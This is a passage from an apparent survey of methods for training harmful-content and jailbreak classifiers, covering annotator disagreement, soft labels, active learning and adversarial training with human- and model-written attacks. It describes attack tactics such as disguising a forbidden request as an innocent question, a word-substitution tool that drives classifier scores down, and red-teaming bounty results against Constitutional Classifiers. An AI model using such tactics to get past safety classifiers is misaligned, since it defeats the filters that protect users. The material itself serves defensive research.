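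Some errors remained, so the developers periodically ran the following check:

1. Split the training set into two halves.
2. Train a separate model on each half.
3. Score each half with the model trained on the other half.
4. Flag every text whose label conflicts with the model's prediction.
5. Audit a random portion of the flagged texts. If more than 30% of the audited texts have the wrong label, relabel all the flagged texts.

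Each model scores only texts it hasn't trained on, because a model can memorise wrong labels in its training data. The 30% rule limits the cost of relabelling. Just above that threshold, the developers pay for about three new labels per corrected error. The audit is necessary because a conflict doesn't prove that the label is wrong. The Qwen Team used a similar split to find "controversial" texts whose labels could reasonably go either way.

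The check works best on isolated errors. If annotators labelled a whole family of jailbreak variants as acceptable, both halves contain the mistake and both models learn it, so the predictions match the labels and the check flags none of them. Markov and colleagues did not measure how much the check helps a classifier resist jailbreak variants.

### What more labels can settle

Let $q$ be the share of all potential annotators who would call a text harmful. If $n$ of them, chosen at random, label the text, the share in the sample typically differs from $q$ by about

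$$\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}}.$$

For $q=0.6$, the standard error of the estimate is 0.22 with five annotators, 0.07 with 50 and 0.02 with 500. More labels therefore give a better estimate of how opinion divides, but however many the developer collects, two new annotators will still disagree 48% of the time.

*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) describes an earlier experiment in which 50 people judged to what extent one sentence followed from another. Their disagreements were reproducible, which random mistakes would not be.

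More labels make the majority more reliable. If 60% of annotators would call a text harmful ($q=0.6$), the majority of a panel of three, the number Zeng and colleagues used for ShieldGemma, will call it acceptable 35% of the time. With a panel of 51, this happens only about 7% of the time. But the larger panel's majority label is still just 1, which doesn't record that 40% of annotators disagree.

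A soft label keeps that information. If the classifier gives the text a probability of harm $p$, the usual training loss with a soft label is

$$-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p).$$

This loss is lowest at $p=q$, so training pulls the classifier's score for this text towards 0.6. With a majority label, the loss is lowest at $p=1$, so training pulls the score towards 1. The score of a classifier trained on soft labels is therefore an estimate of what share of people would object to a text.

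A simpler option is to drop contested texts from the training data, but this can waste information. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues, 2021) found that the level of annotator agreement in the training data strongly affected how well classifiers detected offensive tweets, including tweets on new topics. The paper also reports that low-agreement tweets were still useful for training.

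Sandri and colleagues found smaller effects when they added tweets on which annotators had split three to two to the training set, using the majority labels. F1 rose or fell by at most 1.5 points, depending on why annotators disagreed about the added tweets and the test tweets. Classifiers can't score very high on such tests, because many of the test labels also come from narrow majorities that another panel could reverse. Neither study used jailbreak variants.

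### Minority views and a single policy

*Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) argues that many subjective tasks have no single right answer, so reducing annotators' judgements to one label loses information. A majority vote always discards the minority's view. In the subset of a hate speech dataset used in *Which Examples Should be Multiply Annotated?* (Baumler, Sotnikova and Daumé, 2023), 67.9% of the annotators were cisgender, straight and white, but only 0.4% of the texts targeted that group. Annotators from the targeted groups, who could best recognise an insult, may therefore often have been outvoted.

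Annotators in the minority may also have relevant knowledge that the majority lacks. If only one of five annotators reads Welsh, the other four may label a Welsh request for the biscuit recipe harmless. Majority voting would then mark a jailbreak variant as acceptable, and the classifier would learn to let it through.

The usual reply is that a company must either block or allow each message, and should treat similar messages alike. On this view, annotators should apply the written policy whatever they think of it, and disagreement is a sign that the policy needs clearer wording. Markov and colleagues' calibration sessions follow this approach. The argument is convincing when a rule is vague about something the company can decide, such as whether butter counts as part of the recipe. It is less so for a rule against "demeaning" language, because people can agree on the definition and still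 disagree about whether a particular joke is demeaning.

A developer can train on soft labels and still make a single decision about each text, for example by flagging every text to which the classifier predicts at least 30% of annotators would object. The developer can later move that threshold to make the policy stricter or looser. Majority labels don't allow this, because they are the same for a three-to-two vote as for a unanimous one. Soft labels therefore seem the better default for contested categories. They don't solve the Welsh case, where a soft label of 0.2 is still wrong and the developer needs more annotators who can read the message.

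### Disagreement-aware active learning

Uncertainty sampling keeps choosing to label texts on which annotators disagree, even though a good classifier should score a text near 0.5 when annotators are evenly split on it, no matter how much training data the classifier has.

Baumler and colleagues developed disagreement-aware active learning (DAAL) to avoid this. Their classifier predicts the full distribution of annotators' answers, and DAAL buys labels where the classifier's uncertainty differs most from the disagreement it expects among annotators. It works as follows:

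1. Choose some texts at random and collect several labels for each.
2. Calculate the entropy of each text's labels, and train a second model to predict this entropy from the text alone.
3. Train the classifier on all the labels collected so far, treating each label as a separate example.
4. For each text in the pool, compare the entropy of the classifier's prediction with the predicted entropy of the annotators' labels.
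5. Buy one more label for the text with the largest difference, and return to step 3 until the budget runs out.

To save computing time, the researchers retrained the classifier only after every ten labels. The selection rule is

$$x_b=\arg\max_{x}\,\big|H(f_\theta(x))-f_{\text{ent}}(x)\big|,$$

where $x_b$ is the text selected in round $b$, $f_\theta(x)$ is the classifier's predicted distribution of answers, $H$ is entropy and $f_{\text{ent}}(x)$ is the second model's prediction of the annotators' entropy. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025) offers some support for using a separate model. In a study of the values behind people's arguments, models identified contested cases best when researchers trained them directly for that purpose.

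The table applies the rule to four invented texts with two possible labels, assuming that the second model predicts the annotators' entropy correctly.

| Text | Classifier's score | Classifier's entropy | Annotators' entropy | Selection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contested, classifier unsure | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Clear to people, classifier unsure | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Contested, classifier confident | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
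| Jailbreak that people agree is harmful (item C) | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.14 |

DAAL skips the first text because the classifier is right to be unsure. It requests labels for the second, where the classifier should be more confident, and for the third, where the classifier should be less confident. It gives item C low priority, even though the classifier is badly wrong about it. Entropy measures how divided the answers are, regardless of which answer is most common, so a classifier that is confident of "acceptable" appears to match annotators who unanimously chose "harmful". Like uncertainty sampling, DAAL therefore tends to overlook jailbreaks that a classifier confidently labels "acceptable".

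The researchers tested DAAL on two English datasets that already had several labels per text. Measuring Hate Speech contains comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit, and they used its questions about respect, dehumanisation and genocide. Wikipedia Talk contains comments rated for toxicity. All the questions used five-point scales. Whenever DAAL requested a label for a text, the simulation returned one of that text's existing labels at random.

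The researchers compared DAAL with random selection and uncertainty sampling by counting the labels each method needed to come within 5% of DAAL's best result. They measured results by the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predicted and actual distributions of answers, which is zero when the two are identical. For each question, the table uses whichever of the two alternatives did better.

| Question | Chance that two annotators disagree | Labels the best alternative needed, relative to DAAL |
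|---|---|---|
| Dehumanisation | 69% | 1.80 times as many |
| Respect | 52% | 1.25 times as many |
| Genocide | 37% | More than 1.25 times as many |
| Toxicity, up to 10 labels per text | 52% | 0.97 times as many |
| Toxicity, up to 5 labels per text | 52% | 0.90 times as many |

On dehumanisation, DAAL needed about 566 labels, compared with 1,022 for random selection. Uncertainty sampling did worse than random selection on this question but better on genocide, where annotators agreed more often. On toxicity, uncertainty sampling needed slightly fewer labels than DAAL.

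Baumler and colleagues put the average saving at 24% or more. This appears to be a slip, since elsewhere they give the same result as a ratio of 1.235, which means that the best alternative needed about 24% more labels than DAAL, or that DAAL needed about 19% fewer. The results also vary widely, from a large gain on dehumanisation to a small loss on toxicity.

The second model could be trained on about 100 texts with several labels each, and five labels per text worked best. In the toxicity experiment, DAAL at first selected mostly new texts on which it predicted that annotators would agree. In the second half of training, about two thirds of the labels it acquired were additional labels for texts it had already used, mainly contested ones.

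The labels had already passed quality checks. This matters a great deal because, with careless annotators, the second model would learn to predict carelessness as well as disagreement, and DAAL would spend money measuring it. The experiments did not test jailbreak variants.

### Choosing who labels

DAAL decides which text gets another label but leaves the choice of annotator to chance. van der Meer, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks*, choose both. They first select texts, either at random or by the classifier's uncertainty, and then select one annotator for each text. They compared random choice of the annotator with three other rules:

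- **Label minority** selects the person who has most often given the answer that is rarest in the data so far.
- **Semantic diversity** selects the person whose previous texts are least similar to the new one.
- **Representation diversity** selects the person whose labelling history is least like those of the other available annotators.

The first rule selects for unusual opinions, while semantic diversity mainly spreads each person's work over different subjects. The researchers tested the rules on seven tasks from three datasets. In one task, 172 annotators judged the safety of a chatbot's response in 990 conversations, with an average of 73 labels per conversation. Three tasks concerned moral values in tweets, with about four labels per tweet. The other three were the Measuring Hate Speech questions that Baumler and colleagues used, with about three labels per comment.

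The savings were largest for the chatbot conversations. The table gives several methods' F1 against the majority label and their average F1 for the 10% of annotators whose answers the classifier predicted worst.

| Method | Labels saved compared with using all labels | F1, majority label | F1, worst-served annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labels | – | 59.0 | 12.3 |
| Ordinary active learning, random texts | 0.1% | 59.1 | 13.3 |
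| Ordinary active learning, uncertain texts | 0.1% | 46.2 | 11.7 |
| Uncertain texts, random annotator | 36.8% | 53.2 | 16.7 |
| Uncertain texts, semantic diversity | 38.2% | 63.1 | 18.4 |

The researchers describe this as a saving of up to about 40%. But choosing annotators at random saved nearly as much as choosing them by semantic diversity, so most of the saving came from collecting labels one at a time. Ordinary active learning collected every available label for each text it selected, and the batch size seems to have been large enough to cover all the training conversations in every round. If so, ordinary active learning collected almost all the labels in its first round and could not save any.

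The F1 scores also look noisy. The two versions of ordinary active learning used almost the same number of labels and should have had almost the same data, yet their scores differ by 13 points. Each test set had only about 99 conversations, and the results are averages over three data splits. The gain for the worst-served annotators is plausible, but semantic diversity's lead over random choice is small by comparison.

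On the other datasets, choosing annotators made little difference. For the moral value of care, ordinary active learning, which selects uncertain texts, saved about 12% of the labels, while the versions that also chose annotators saved at most 5.6%. On dehumanisation, both approaches could save about 60% with similar accuracy. Van der Meer and colleagues conclude that their method needs a large and varied pool of annotators. The simulation used only three or four existing labels per text, so there were few annotators to choose from.

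Actively seeking unusual opinions can also exaggerate disagreement. On the chatbot conversations, the label-minority and representation-diversity rules soon gave the training data a realistic amount of disagreement, but later raised it above that level. A developer who used these rules to set a soft-label threshold would risk flagging too much. The study did not measure performance on jailbreak variants.

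### Learning how much to trust each annotator

Soft labels normally give every annotator the same weight. In *Soft-Label Integration for Robust Toxicity Classification*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024) instead train a small model to set the weight of each annotator's label for a given text. Their main datasets contain questions in 15 categories and chatbot responses labelled toxic or non-toxic. Each text has labels from three people and three language models.

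The method adjusts the weights at one level and trains the classifier at another:

$$\min_{w}\;R\big(D_v,\theta^*(w)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^*(w)\in\arg\min_{\theta}L(D_{\text{tr}},\theta;w).$$

Here $w$ stands for the annotators' weights and $\theta$ for the classifier's parameters. $L$ is the ordinary loss on the training set $D_{\text{tr}}$, with weighted soft labels as targets. $R$ is the loss on $D_v$, a set of 1,000 examples with verified labels. The researchers divided the examples into groups by topic and correct label, and $R$ counts only the group with the highest loss. Each training step has three parts:

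1. Make a trial update of the classifier with the current weights.
2. Change the weights so that the trial classifier would do better on its worst group.
3. Update the real classifier with the new weights.

The method is meant to stop the classifier from relying on surface features. In the response data, 82% of non-toxic responses contained "I cannot", so a classifier could learn to pass any response with that phrase. If toxic responses on some topic often contain the phrase, that group will have a high loss, and the method will adjust the weights to reduce it.

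The table shows accuracy averaged over all groups and accuracy on the worst group. The third row is for a classifier trained only on the 1,000 verified examples.

| Training method | Questions, average | Questions, worst group | Responses, average | Responses, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 73.8% | 66.6% | 79.2% | 59.6% |
| Equal-weight soft labels | 74.8% | 67.7% | 85.5% | 62.6% |
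| Verified examples only | 65.3% | 54.1% | 85.0% | 67.1% |
| Two-level method | 78.4% | 69.4% | 89.8% | 77.8% |

The two-level method did best on every measure, with its largest gain on the worst group of responses. It also led on HateXplain, a public hate speech dataset, with a worst-group accuracy of 72.5%, compared with 69.8% for the best alternative. Training took about twice as long as with simpler methods.

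Some of the gain probably comes from the verified labels. On responses, a classifier trained only on 1,000 verified examples was better than one trained on majority labels for the full training set of about 28,000. The learned weights also seem to help, because when Cheng and colleagues combined majority voting with a worst-group objective, worst-group accuracy on responses rose only to 62.3%.

Both this method and DAAL, by Baumler and colleagues, use soft labels, but DAAL uses them to try to preserve the range of opinion. This method assumes that each text has one correct label and that some annotators are more reliable than others, so its weights are meant to recover that label. It therefore suits a company that wants one consistent policy better than one that wants to know how opinion is divided.

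Worst-group accuracy, which the paper presents as a test of robustness under distribution shift, measures robustness only to a mild shift. The groups are combinations of topics and labels that also occur in the verified examples, so the classifier isn't tested on a new kind of text. One of the paper's example responses carries a "jailbreak" tag, but Cheng and colleagues did not hold out any attack family from training or report accuracy on jailbreak variants separately.

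### Adversarial training with several annotators

Doubtful labels cause a further problem in adversarial training. Suppose three of five annotators label a text harmful and the classifier labels it acceptable. The text exposes a weakness in the classifier if the majority is right, but if the majority is wrong, training on the text and its rewrites will teach the classifier to repeat the annotators' mistake.

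*Misclassification-Aware Robust Learning from Multiple Human Labelers (Student Abstract)* (Wang, Ma et al., 2026) addresses this problem with a method called MALC. It builds on earlier findings that misclassified examples affect a model's final robustness much more than correctly classified ones. When annotators vary in skill, their labels alone don't reliably show which examples the model has misclassified. MALC alternates between generating adversarial examples and estimating the parameters of the learning problem, so that training can treat misclassified and correctly classified examples differently.

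The researchers report that MALC outperformed earlier methods for learning from several annotators, whether or not attackers knew the model's internals. The abstract includes no figures or dataset names and does not mention jailbreaks. Adversarial examples in machine learning are often tiny numerical changes to images, which are very different from a harmful request rewritten as a shopping question. MALC's results are therefore weak evidence about harm classifiers, although harm classifiers do face the labelling problem it addresses.

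## Training on attacks written by people

Developers can also pay people to write texts that fool the classifier, and then train it on those texts. Three studies, of offensive language, hate speech and descriptions of injury, found that this made classifiers harder to fool with similar attacks but did not eliminate failures. Experiments on other language tasks suggest that the training may help little with other kinds of text.

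### The human loop

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. An attacker writes a text that breaks the policy, or rewrites an existing one.
2. The attacker sees the classifier's score and revises the text until the classifier passes it.
3. Other people check that the final text still breaks the policy.
4. The developer adds the text to the training set and retrains the classifier.
5. The attackers start again on the new classifier.

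Suppose an attacker asks the bakery's chatbot for the house biscuit recipe, and the classifier scores the message at 0.97. The attacker rewords it as "What goes into the house biscuit, and how much of each?", which scores 0.60. The attacker then tries the question about what to put in a shopping bag. It scores 0.02, so the attacker submits it. A second person confirms that a full answer would give away the recipe.

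Uncertainty sampling would miss the shopping question, as it would miss item C in the earlier tables. The attacker who wrote the question knows its intent, so a low score is immediate evidence of an error. The developer also doesn't have to wait for a user to send the question.

Step 3 is essential because the easiest way to make a harmful text look harmless is to make it less harmful. Without this check, the developer would train the classifier to flag acceptable messages.

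### Offensive messages in conversation

Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, ran an early version of this loop at Facebook. They trained their first classifier on about 115,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Crowdworkers then tried to write messages that the classifier labelled safe but that they considered unacceptable in a friendly chat with a stranger. Each worker could score up to five points, with two attempts at each. The researchers retrained the classifier after every 1,000 successful messages, for three rounds.

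The workers' average score fell from 4.56 points in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. From the second round on, a message had to fool both the original classifier and the newest one. This hardly affected the scores, since fewer than 1% of messages fooled the newest classifier but not the original.

For comparison, other workers wrote 3,000 offensive messages without trying to fool a classifier. About 18% of these contained profanity, compared with 2.6% of the first-round attacks. In samples of 100 messages from each group, the attacks more often used negation (23% against 12%) and figurative language (19% against 11%), and more often required world knowledge (14% against 8%). The table gives F1 for the offensive class after training on each kind of message.

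| Test set | Original classifier | With ordinary offensive messages | With attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 82.1 | 78.0 |
| Ordinary offensive messages | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.7 |
| Attacks from all three rounds | 0.0 | 41.8 | 67.6 |

The original classifier scores zero on the attacks because every attack had to fool it. Training on attacks improved detection of other attacks far more than training on ordinary messages did, but it lowered F1 on the Wikipedia comments by about five points. Recall on those comments rose from 81.5% to 86.1%, while precision fell from 85.3% to 71.4%, so the retrained classifier wrongly flagged more harmless comments.

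The choice of safe examples may have contributed to this. They came from friendly conversations between strangers and did not include harmless messages written to look offensive. Training therefore did little to teach the classifier the difference between an insult and an innocent message with similar wording.

The third round provides some evidence that training on one set of attacks helps against later ones. A classifier trained on only the first round of attacks had an F1 of 32.1 on third-round attacks, compared with 13.7 for one trained on all the ordinary offensive messages. Both scores are poor, but the classifier trained on attacks had seen only a third as many offensive messages.

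The researchers then had workers continue an existing conversation with an offensive reply instead of writing a message from scratch. One worker told someone who enjoyed reading that reading the menu doesn't count. The average score rose from 1.6 to 2.89, although the workers faced the classifier trained on all three rounds. That classifier received only the final message, so it could not recognise an insult that depended on the conversation. After training on 2,400 such replies, a version that received the earlier messages had an F1 of 66.4, compared with 59.0 for a version that did not.

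### Hate speech over four rounds

In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) asked twenty trained annotators to write difficult harmless texts as well as hateful ones. The annotators wrote 41,255 texts over four rounds, 54% of them hateful. The first classifier had trained on 11 public datasets with about 469,000 texts.

In the first round, the annotators relied on their own ideas and the classifier's feedback. In the second, the researchers gave them a list of known weaknesses in hate speech classifiers. In the last two rounds, the annotators drew on real hateful websites. From the second round on, half the texts were slightly edited versions of existing texts, with the edits reversing the correct label, for example by changing the target of an attack from an ethnic group to the local council. Training on such pairs should discourage a classifier from relying on surface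 features, since the two texts share most of their words.

The researchers used experts to settle disagreements. In the first round, another annotator checked each text. Experts then reviewed the 1,011 disputed texts, discarded 385 and settled the label or wording of the rest. In later rounds, three to five annotators checked each original text that had fooled the classifier, and one checked each edited text. Experts reviewed an original text if at least two annotators objected to it, and an edited text if its one checker objected. They reviewed 760 to 981 texts in each of these rounds.

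This gives each text one label under a common definition of hate but, unlike a soft label, doesn't preserve the range of opinion. Annotators seem to have disagreed more as the project went on. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more than by chance, fell from 0.82 in the second round to 0.55 and 0.52 in the next two. Over the same rounds, the share of hateful texts containing subtle or implicit abuse rose from 15% to 29%. Annotators tend to disagree more about such texts, so the labels become less dependable as attackers move towards subtler abuse.

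The table shows how often texts in each round fooled the latest classifier.

| Round | All texts misclassified | Harmless texts wrongly flagged | Hateful texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.7% | 64.6% | 49.2% |
| 2 | 34.3% | 38.9% | 29.7% |
| 3 | 27.8% | 20.5% | 35.1% |
| 4 | 27.7% | 23.7% | 31.7% |

The overall error rate halved, but the share of hateful texts that the classifier missed did not fall after the second round. Vidgen and colleagues point out that these rates understate the improvement, because the annotators were also getting better at fooling classifiers.

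A fixed test set avoids this problem. On test texts from the fourth round, the original classifier had an F1 of 60.9, averaged over the hateful and harmless classes. Training on the first round left the score at 60.9, adding the second round raised it to 74.8, and adding the third round raised it to 76.0. None of these classifiers had trained on fourth-round texts.

The first round's data therefore didn't improve performance on the fourth round, although it raised F1 on the first round's own test set from 44.8 to 90.2. A developer who looked only at that test set would have overestimated the benefit of the first round. Almost all the gain on fourth-round texts came from the second round, which introduced both the list of weaknesses and the small edits. The study doesn't separate the effects of these two changes. Some of the gain may also have come from training on the same format, since half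 the fourth-round texts were small edits too.

On HateCheck, a separate collection of 3,728 texts that tests for 29 specific strengths and weaknesses, accuracy rose from 60% for the original classifier to 95% for the one trained on three rounds. The test was not fully independent of the training data, because annotators were given a list of similar weaknesses and 21 of their texts matched HateCheck texts apart from capital letters and punctuation.

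The researchers also found that a classifier can learn the habits of individual writers. In the second round, the classifier performed well on texts by annotators who had also written training texts, but substantially worse on texts by annotators whose work had been held out of training. The researchers therefore took about half of each test set from people who had written none of the training texts.

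### Injuries in stories and the time to find a failure

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, wanted to see how close a classifier could come to never failing. At Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety organisation, they built a filter for a language model that read three sentences of a story and proposed a fourth. The classifier scored each proposed sentence for whether it introduced a new injury, and the system discarded any that scored above a threshold.

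The classifier began with 166,210 labelled story excerpts. The researchers then added attacks in three stages:

1. Contractors wrote 1,492 attacks by hand.
2. A language model paraphrased successful attacks, which added 12,514 excerpts.
3. Contractors produced 4,904 more with a rewriting tool.

At each stage, the researchers removed as many ordinary excerpts as they added attacks. A larger training set therefore could not explain any improvement.

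The tool highlights the words that most affect the classifier's score. When an attacker clicks on a word, the tool lists plausible replacements in order of how much each would lower the score. In one recorded session, an attacker used the tool and manual edits to lower the score of an excerpt about a search among dead bodies from 0.67 to 0.002 in 23 minutes.

The researchers could not tell from an ordinary test set whether the training had worked. Among 100,033 new excerpts, 2,447 of which contained injuries, the original and final classifiers each missed two injuries, and a classifier from an intermediate stage missed three. With so few misses, the researchers would have needed a far larger test set to detect even a large difference.

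They therefore measured how long it took contractors to find a failure:

$$\text{mean time to failure}=\frac{\text{total time spent attacking}}{\text{number of successful attacks}}.$$

In the main test with the tool, contractors worked on a randomly assigned classifier each day without knowing which one it was. Two other contractors checked every successful attack, and if they disagreed, a third decided. The table gives times for the original and final classifiers in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

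| Method of attack | Original classifier | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 20 (16–24) | 44 (31–67) |
| With the tool | 13 (12–14) | 26 (24–29) |

Time to failure can distinguish two classifiers that look identical on ordinary text, because attackers search for errors that a random sample rarely contains and find enough of them to compare. The measure also gives a rough idea of how much effort an attack takes. At these rates, someone attacking by hand for eight hours would find about 24 failures in the original classifier and 11 in the final one, which is a real improvement but not enough to stop a determined attacker.

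The result depends on the attackers' skill, their tools and what counts as a failure. Ziegler and colleagues counted any excerpt that got past the classifier as a failure. Cunningham and colleagues' 100-hour figure was for one attack that worked on all the target questions, so comparing the two results would not show which classifier is stronger.

The final classifier trained on attacks from both methods in the table. The intermediate classifiers are a better test of transfer because they had not yet trained on attacks made with the tool. Contractors using the tool needed more time against each successive classifier, so training on the earlier attacks gave some protection. However, the tool may change how people search more than what kinds of text they find.

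Adversarial training did not worsen performance on ordinary excerpts. The false positive rate was 25.5% before it and 24.5% after. A threshold of about 0.002 caused these very high rates, but they did little harm here because the language model could propose another sentence, and human raters found the filtered stories about as good as the unfiltered ones. A company that used the same threshold on users' prompts would refuse a quarter of the harmless ones.

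Most of the system's reliability also comes from this strict threshold. Without a filter, about 2.4% of the proposed sentences introduced an injury. The researchers estimate that 0.003% of accepted sentences did so with the original classifier and 0.002% with the final one, a difference well within the margin of error. Adversarial training made attacks slower, but it had no measurable effect on how often the system failed when no one was attacking it.

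### Why failures remained

The attacks that fooled Ziegler and colleagues' final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones. This suggests that most of the remaining failures were old weaknesses the contractors had not yet found, rather than new ones caused by the training. The researchers think many of these failures were due to the classifier's small size of 304 million parameters.

Another reason was that the contractors tended to look for borderline cases. In samples of ten attacks on each classifier, the worst attack on the original described a missing hand, while the worst on the final one only implied that a character's father had died. It was debatable whether some of these attacks exposed real failures. Labellers disagreed about 10.2% of the adversarial excerpts in the test data, compared with 0.4% of the ordinary ones, and they could not answer "unsure" because of a misunderstanding.

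But the classifier still failed on blatant cases. After about an hour with the tool, one of the researchers found a sentence that passed the classifier even though it stated that a man's heart exploded and he died instantly. The researchers searched for failures differently from the contractors, and training on the contractors' attacks had not removed this weakness. This suggests that a developer needs attackers who think differently from one another as well as many attacks.

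In a retrospective, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022), the team explains that it originally wanted a system that, as far as it could tell, never produced an injury. The team thought this would have been the first demonstration of a deep learning system avoiding a hard-to-define catastrophe with extremely high reliability, and it acknowledges that it fell short.

### Whether the data helps with other text

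Attackers write whatever fools the model they are attacking, so their texts may be a skewed sample of what a model needs to learn. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, tested this by randomly assigning crowdworkers to write questions either to fool one of two models or without a model. All the workers received the same passages and base pay, with a bonus for each question that fooled the model. The researchers then trained models on equal numbers of questions from each group.

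Adversarial questions usually made better training data than ordinary questions for adversarial tests, including tests built by other researchers. On one of these, a model trained on adversarial questions gave exactly the right answer 21.9% of the time, compared with 12.8% after training on ordinary questions. On 12 datasets from other subjects and sources, ordinary questions were generally the better training data. For the model BERT, they were significantly better on nine of the 12, and by more than ten percentage points on six of those.

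The workers' incentives may explain this. BERT was probably good at questions about dates and people, so workers who wanted the bonus avoided them. In test sets of equal size, only 50 of the questions that fooled BERT began with "when", compared with 148 of the ordinary ones. A model trained on the adversarial set therefore had fewer examples of a common kind of question.

Kaushik and colleagues also found that a random sample of all the attackers' questions usually made better training data than only the questions that fooled the model. Developers who discard failed attacks, as Dinan and colleagues did, may therefore be losing useful examples. Adding adversarial questions to the original training data narrowed the performance gap with training on ordinary questions but did not close it in every case.

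Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, replied that one round is too few. If the developer retrains the model after every round, attackers have to keep finding new weaknesses, and over many rounds their examples should cover most of the task. They ran 20 rounds of data collection for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a passage. One group of workers wrote statements without a model, another attacked a fixed model, and a third attacked a model that the researchers updated after each round. At least three other workers checked each label.

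Experts wrote the test questions without trying to fool a model. Ordinary data gave the highest accuracy for the first four rounds, but its benefits soon levelled off. After 20 rounds, the model trained on attacks against the updated model had the highest accuracy, at 84.4%, and made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data. People scored 93.2%. The advantage was smaller for a different model, which scored 85.8% when trained on the adversarial data and 83.1% when trained on the ordinary data. Each adversarial example cost about twice as much to collect.

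The training and test statements all concerned the same ten passages. On two outside test sets, the models did about equally well whichever data they had trained on. Wallace and colleagues therefore show that many rounds can improve coverage of familiar material, but their results don't resolve the concern about unfamiliar text.

Neither study tested harm classifiers, which face users who are trying to make them fail. Question-answering systems rarely face such users, so the gains Kaushik and colleagues found on other people's adversarial tests may be more relevant to jailbreaks than the losses they found on ordinary questions. Those losses still matter because a harm classifier must also handle ordinary traffic, and the false alarms in Dinan and colleagues' study show that its performance on that traffic can get worse.

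### People as attackers in recent work

Human attacks become more expensive as a classifier improves. At 26 minutes each, 1,000 new attacks on Ziegler and colleagues' final classifier would take contractors more than 430 hours, even with the tool. Language models can write attacks much more cheaply, and some recent projects train on these attacks and use people mainly for testing. Constitutional Classifiers, for instance, trained its classifiers on text written by language models and then invited people to try to break the trained classifiers.

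Human testers can still influence the next version of a classifier without contributing training examples. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, redesigned their classifier after testers succeeded in attacking it. Keeping the testers' attacks out of the training data also means they can be used to test the classifier on attacks it hasn't seen. A developer who wants human attacks for both training and testing should at least get them from different people, because Vidgen and colleagues' classifiers depended heavily on who had written the texts.

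## Training on attacks written by models

Developers who train a classifier on attacks written by a language model must decide how closely that model should adapt to the classifier. Some generate all the attacks before training starts. Others train the model on the classifier's mistakes, or use an attacker that keeps adding new disguises as the classifier improves. In one study that used equal amounts of data, a classifier missed about half as many harmful prompts when the attacker adapted to it as when the attacks were fixed in advance. But the classifier also blocked many more harmless prompts unless its training included disguised harmless prompts.

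### Attacks written in advance

For Constitutional Classifiers, Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic start from a "constitution", a list in plain language of what the classifier should block and what it should allow. In the version for chemical weapons, buying restricted chemicals is on the first list and explaining high-school chemistry is on the second. They build the training data in four steps:

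1. A language model without safety training writes requests in every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model filters out refusals.
2. Automatic changes, such as translation, paraphrase and known kinds of disguise, multiply these texts. Some texts go through several changes in a row.
3. A language model that has descriptions of known jailbreak techniques writes further attacks.
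4. The researchers add ordinary harmless texts, which they obtained from contractors and not from users.

The changes in step 2 are meant to preserve meaning, so each variant keeps the original's label. If the policy changes, the developers can edit the constitution and generate the data again without needing new annotators. But the classifier's mistakes don't directly influence which attacks the generator writes.

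With the false positive rate held constant, classifiers generally caught more attacks when their training data included more kinds of changes. Larger classifiers and larger training sets also helped. Sharma and colleagues had earlier tried to train a language model to resist attacks that had succeeded, but found that the resistance did not reliably carry over to new settings, for example from ordinary text to computer code.

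### The prototype and its successor

The paper's best-known results come from two systems. The first was a prototype that Anthropic invited 405 people to attack, and about 183 actively took part. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, an attack that gets detailed answers to the vast majority of questions in a dangerous field. Participants tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

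Participants submitted 113 reports, and none answered all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Nine reports answered more than six questions at that level of detail. When the researchers required about as much detail as an unguarded model gives, the best report answered five questions, and the best participant answered six across all their reports. One report had seemed to succeed completely because a software fault let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged a response.

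The prototype did leak answers to individual questions. The easiest was answered in more than 30 reports and the hardest in four. Sharma and colleagues consider this less serious than a universal jailbreak, because someone without expertise would need reliable help at every stage of a long process. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten stages, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6%. But this calculation assumes that the stages are independent and equally hard. Even under those assumptions, someone who already knows five of the stages has about an 8% chance of getting the other five answers.

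A bigger problem is that the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The human test therefore shows that a very strict classifier can stop universal jailbreaks for thousands of hours, but it doesn't show that a usable classifier can.

To make the second system usable, the researchers expanded the list of permitted content, varied the training data in more ways, reset the thresholds and switched to a smaller base model. On 5,000 real conversations, the new classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions. Running the classifiers increased the compute needed for the protected model by 23.7%.

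Sharma and colleagues tested this version automatically, with 5,681 jailbreak attempts built from techniques and changes that were absent from the data augmentation. Fewer than 5% succeeded, compared with 86% against the same language model without classifiers. This is good evidence that the classifiers resist unfamiliar disguises. But Anthropic's researchers assembled both the training and test attacks, the attempts covered only ten questions about chemical weapons, and no attacker could react to the new classifiers' decisions.

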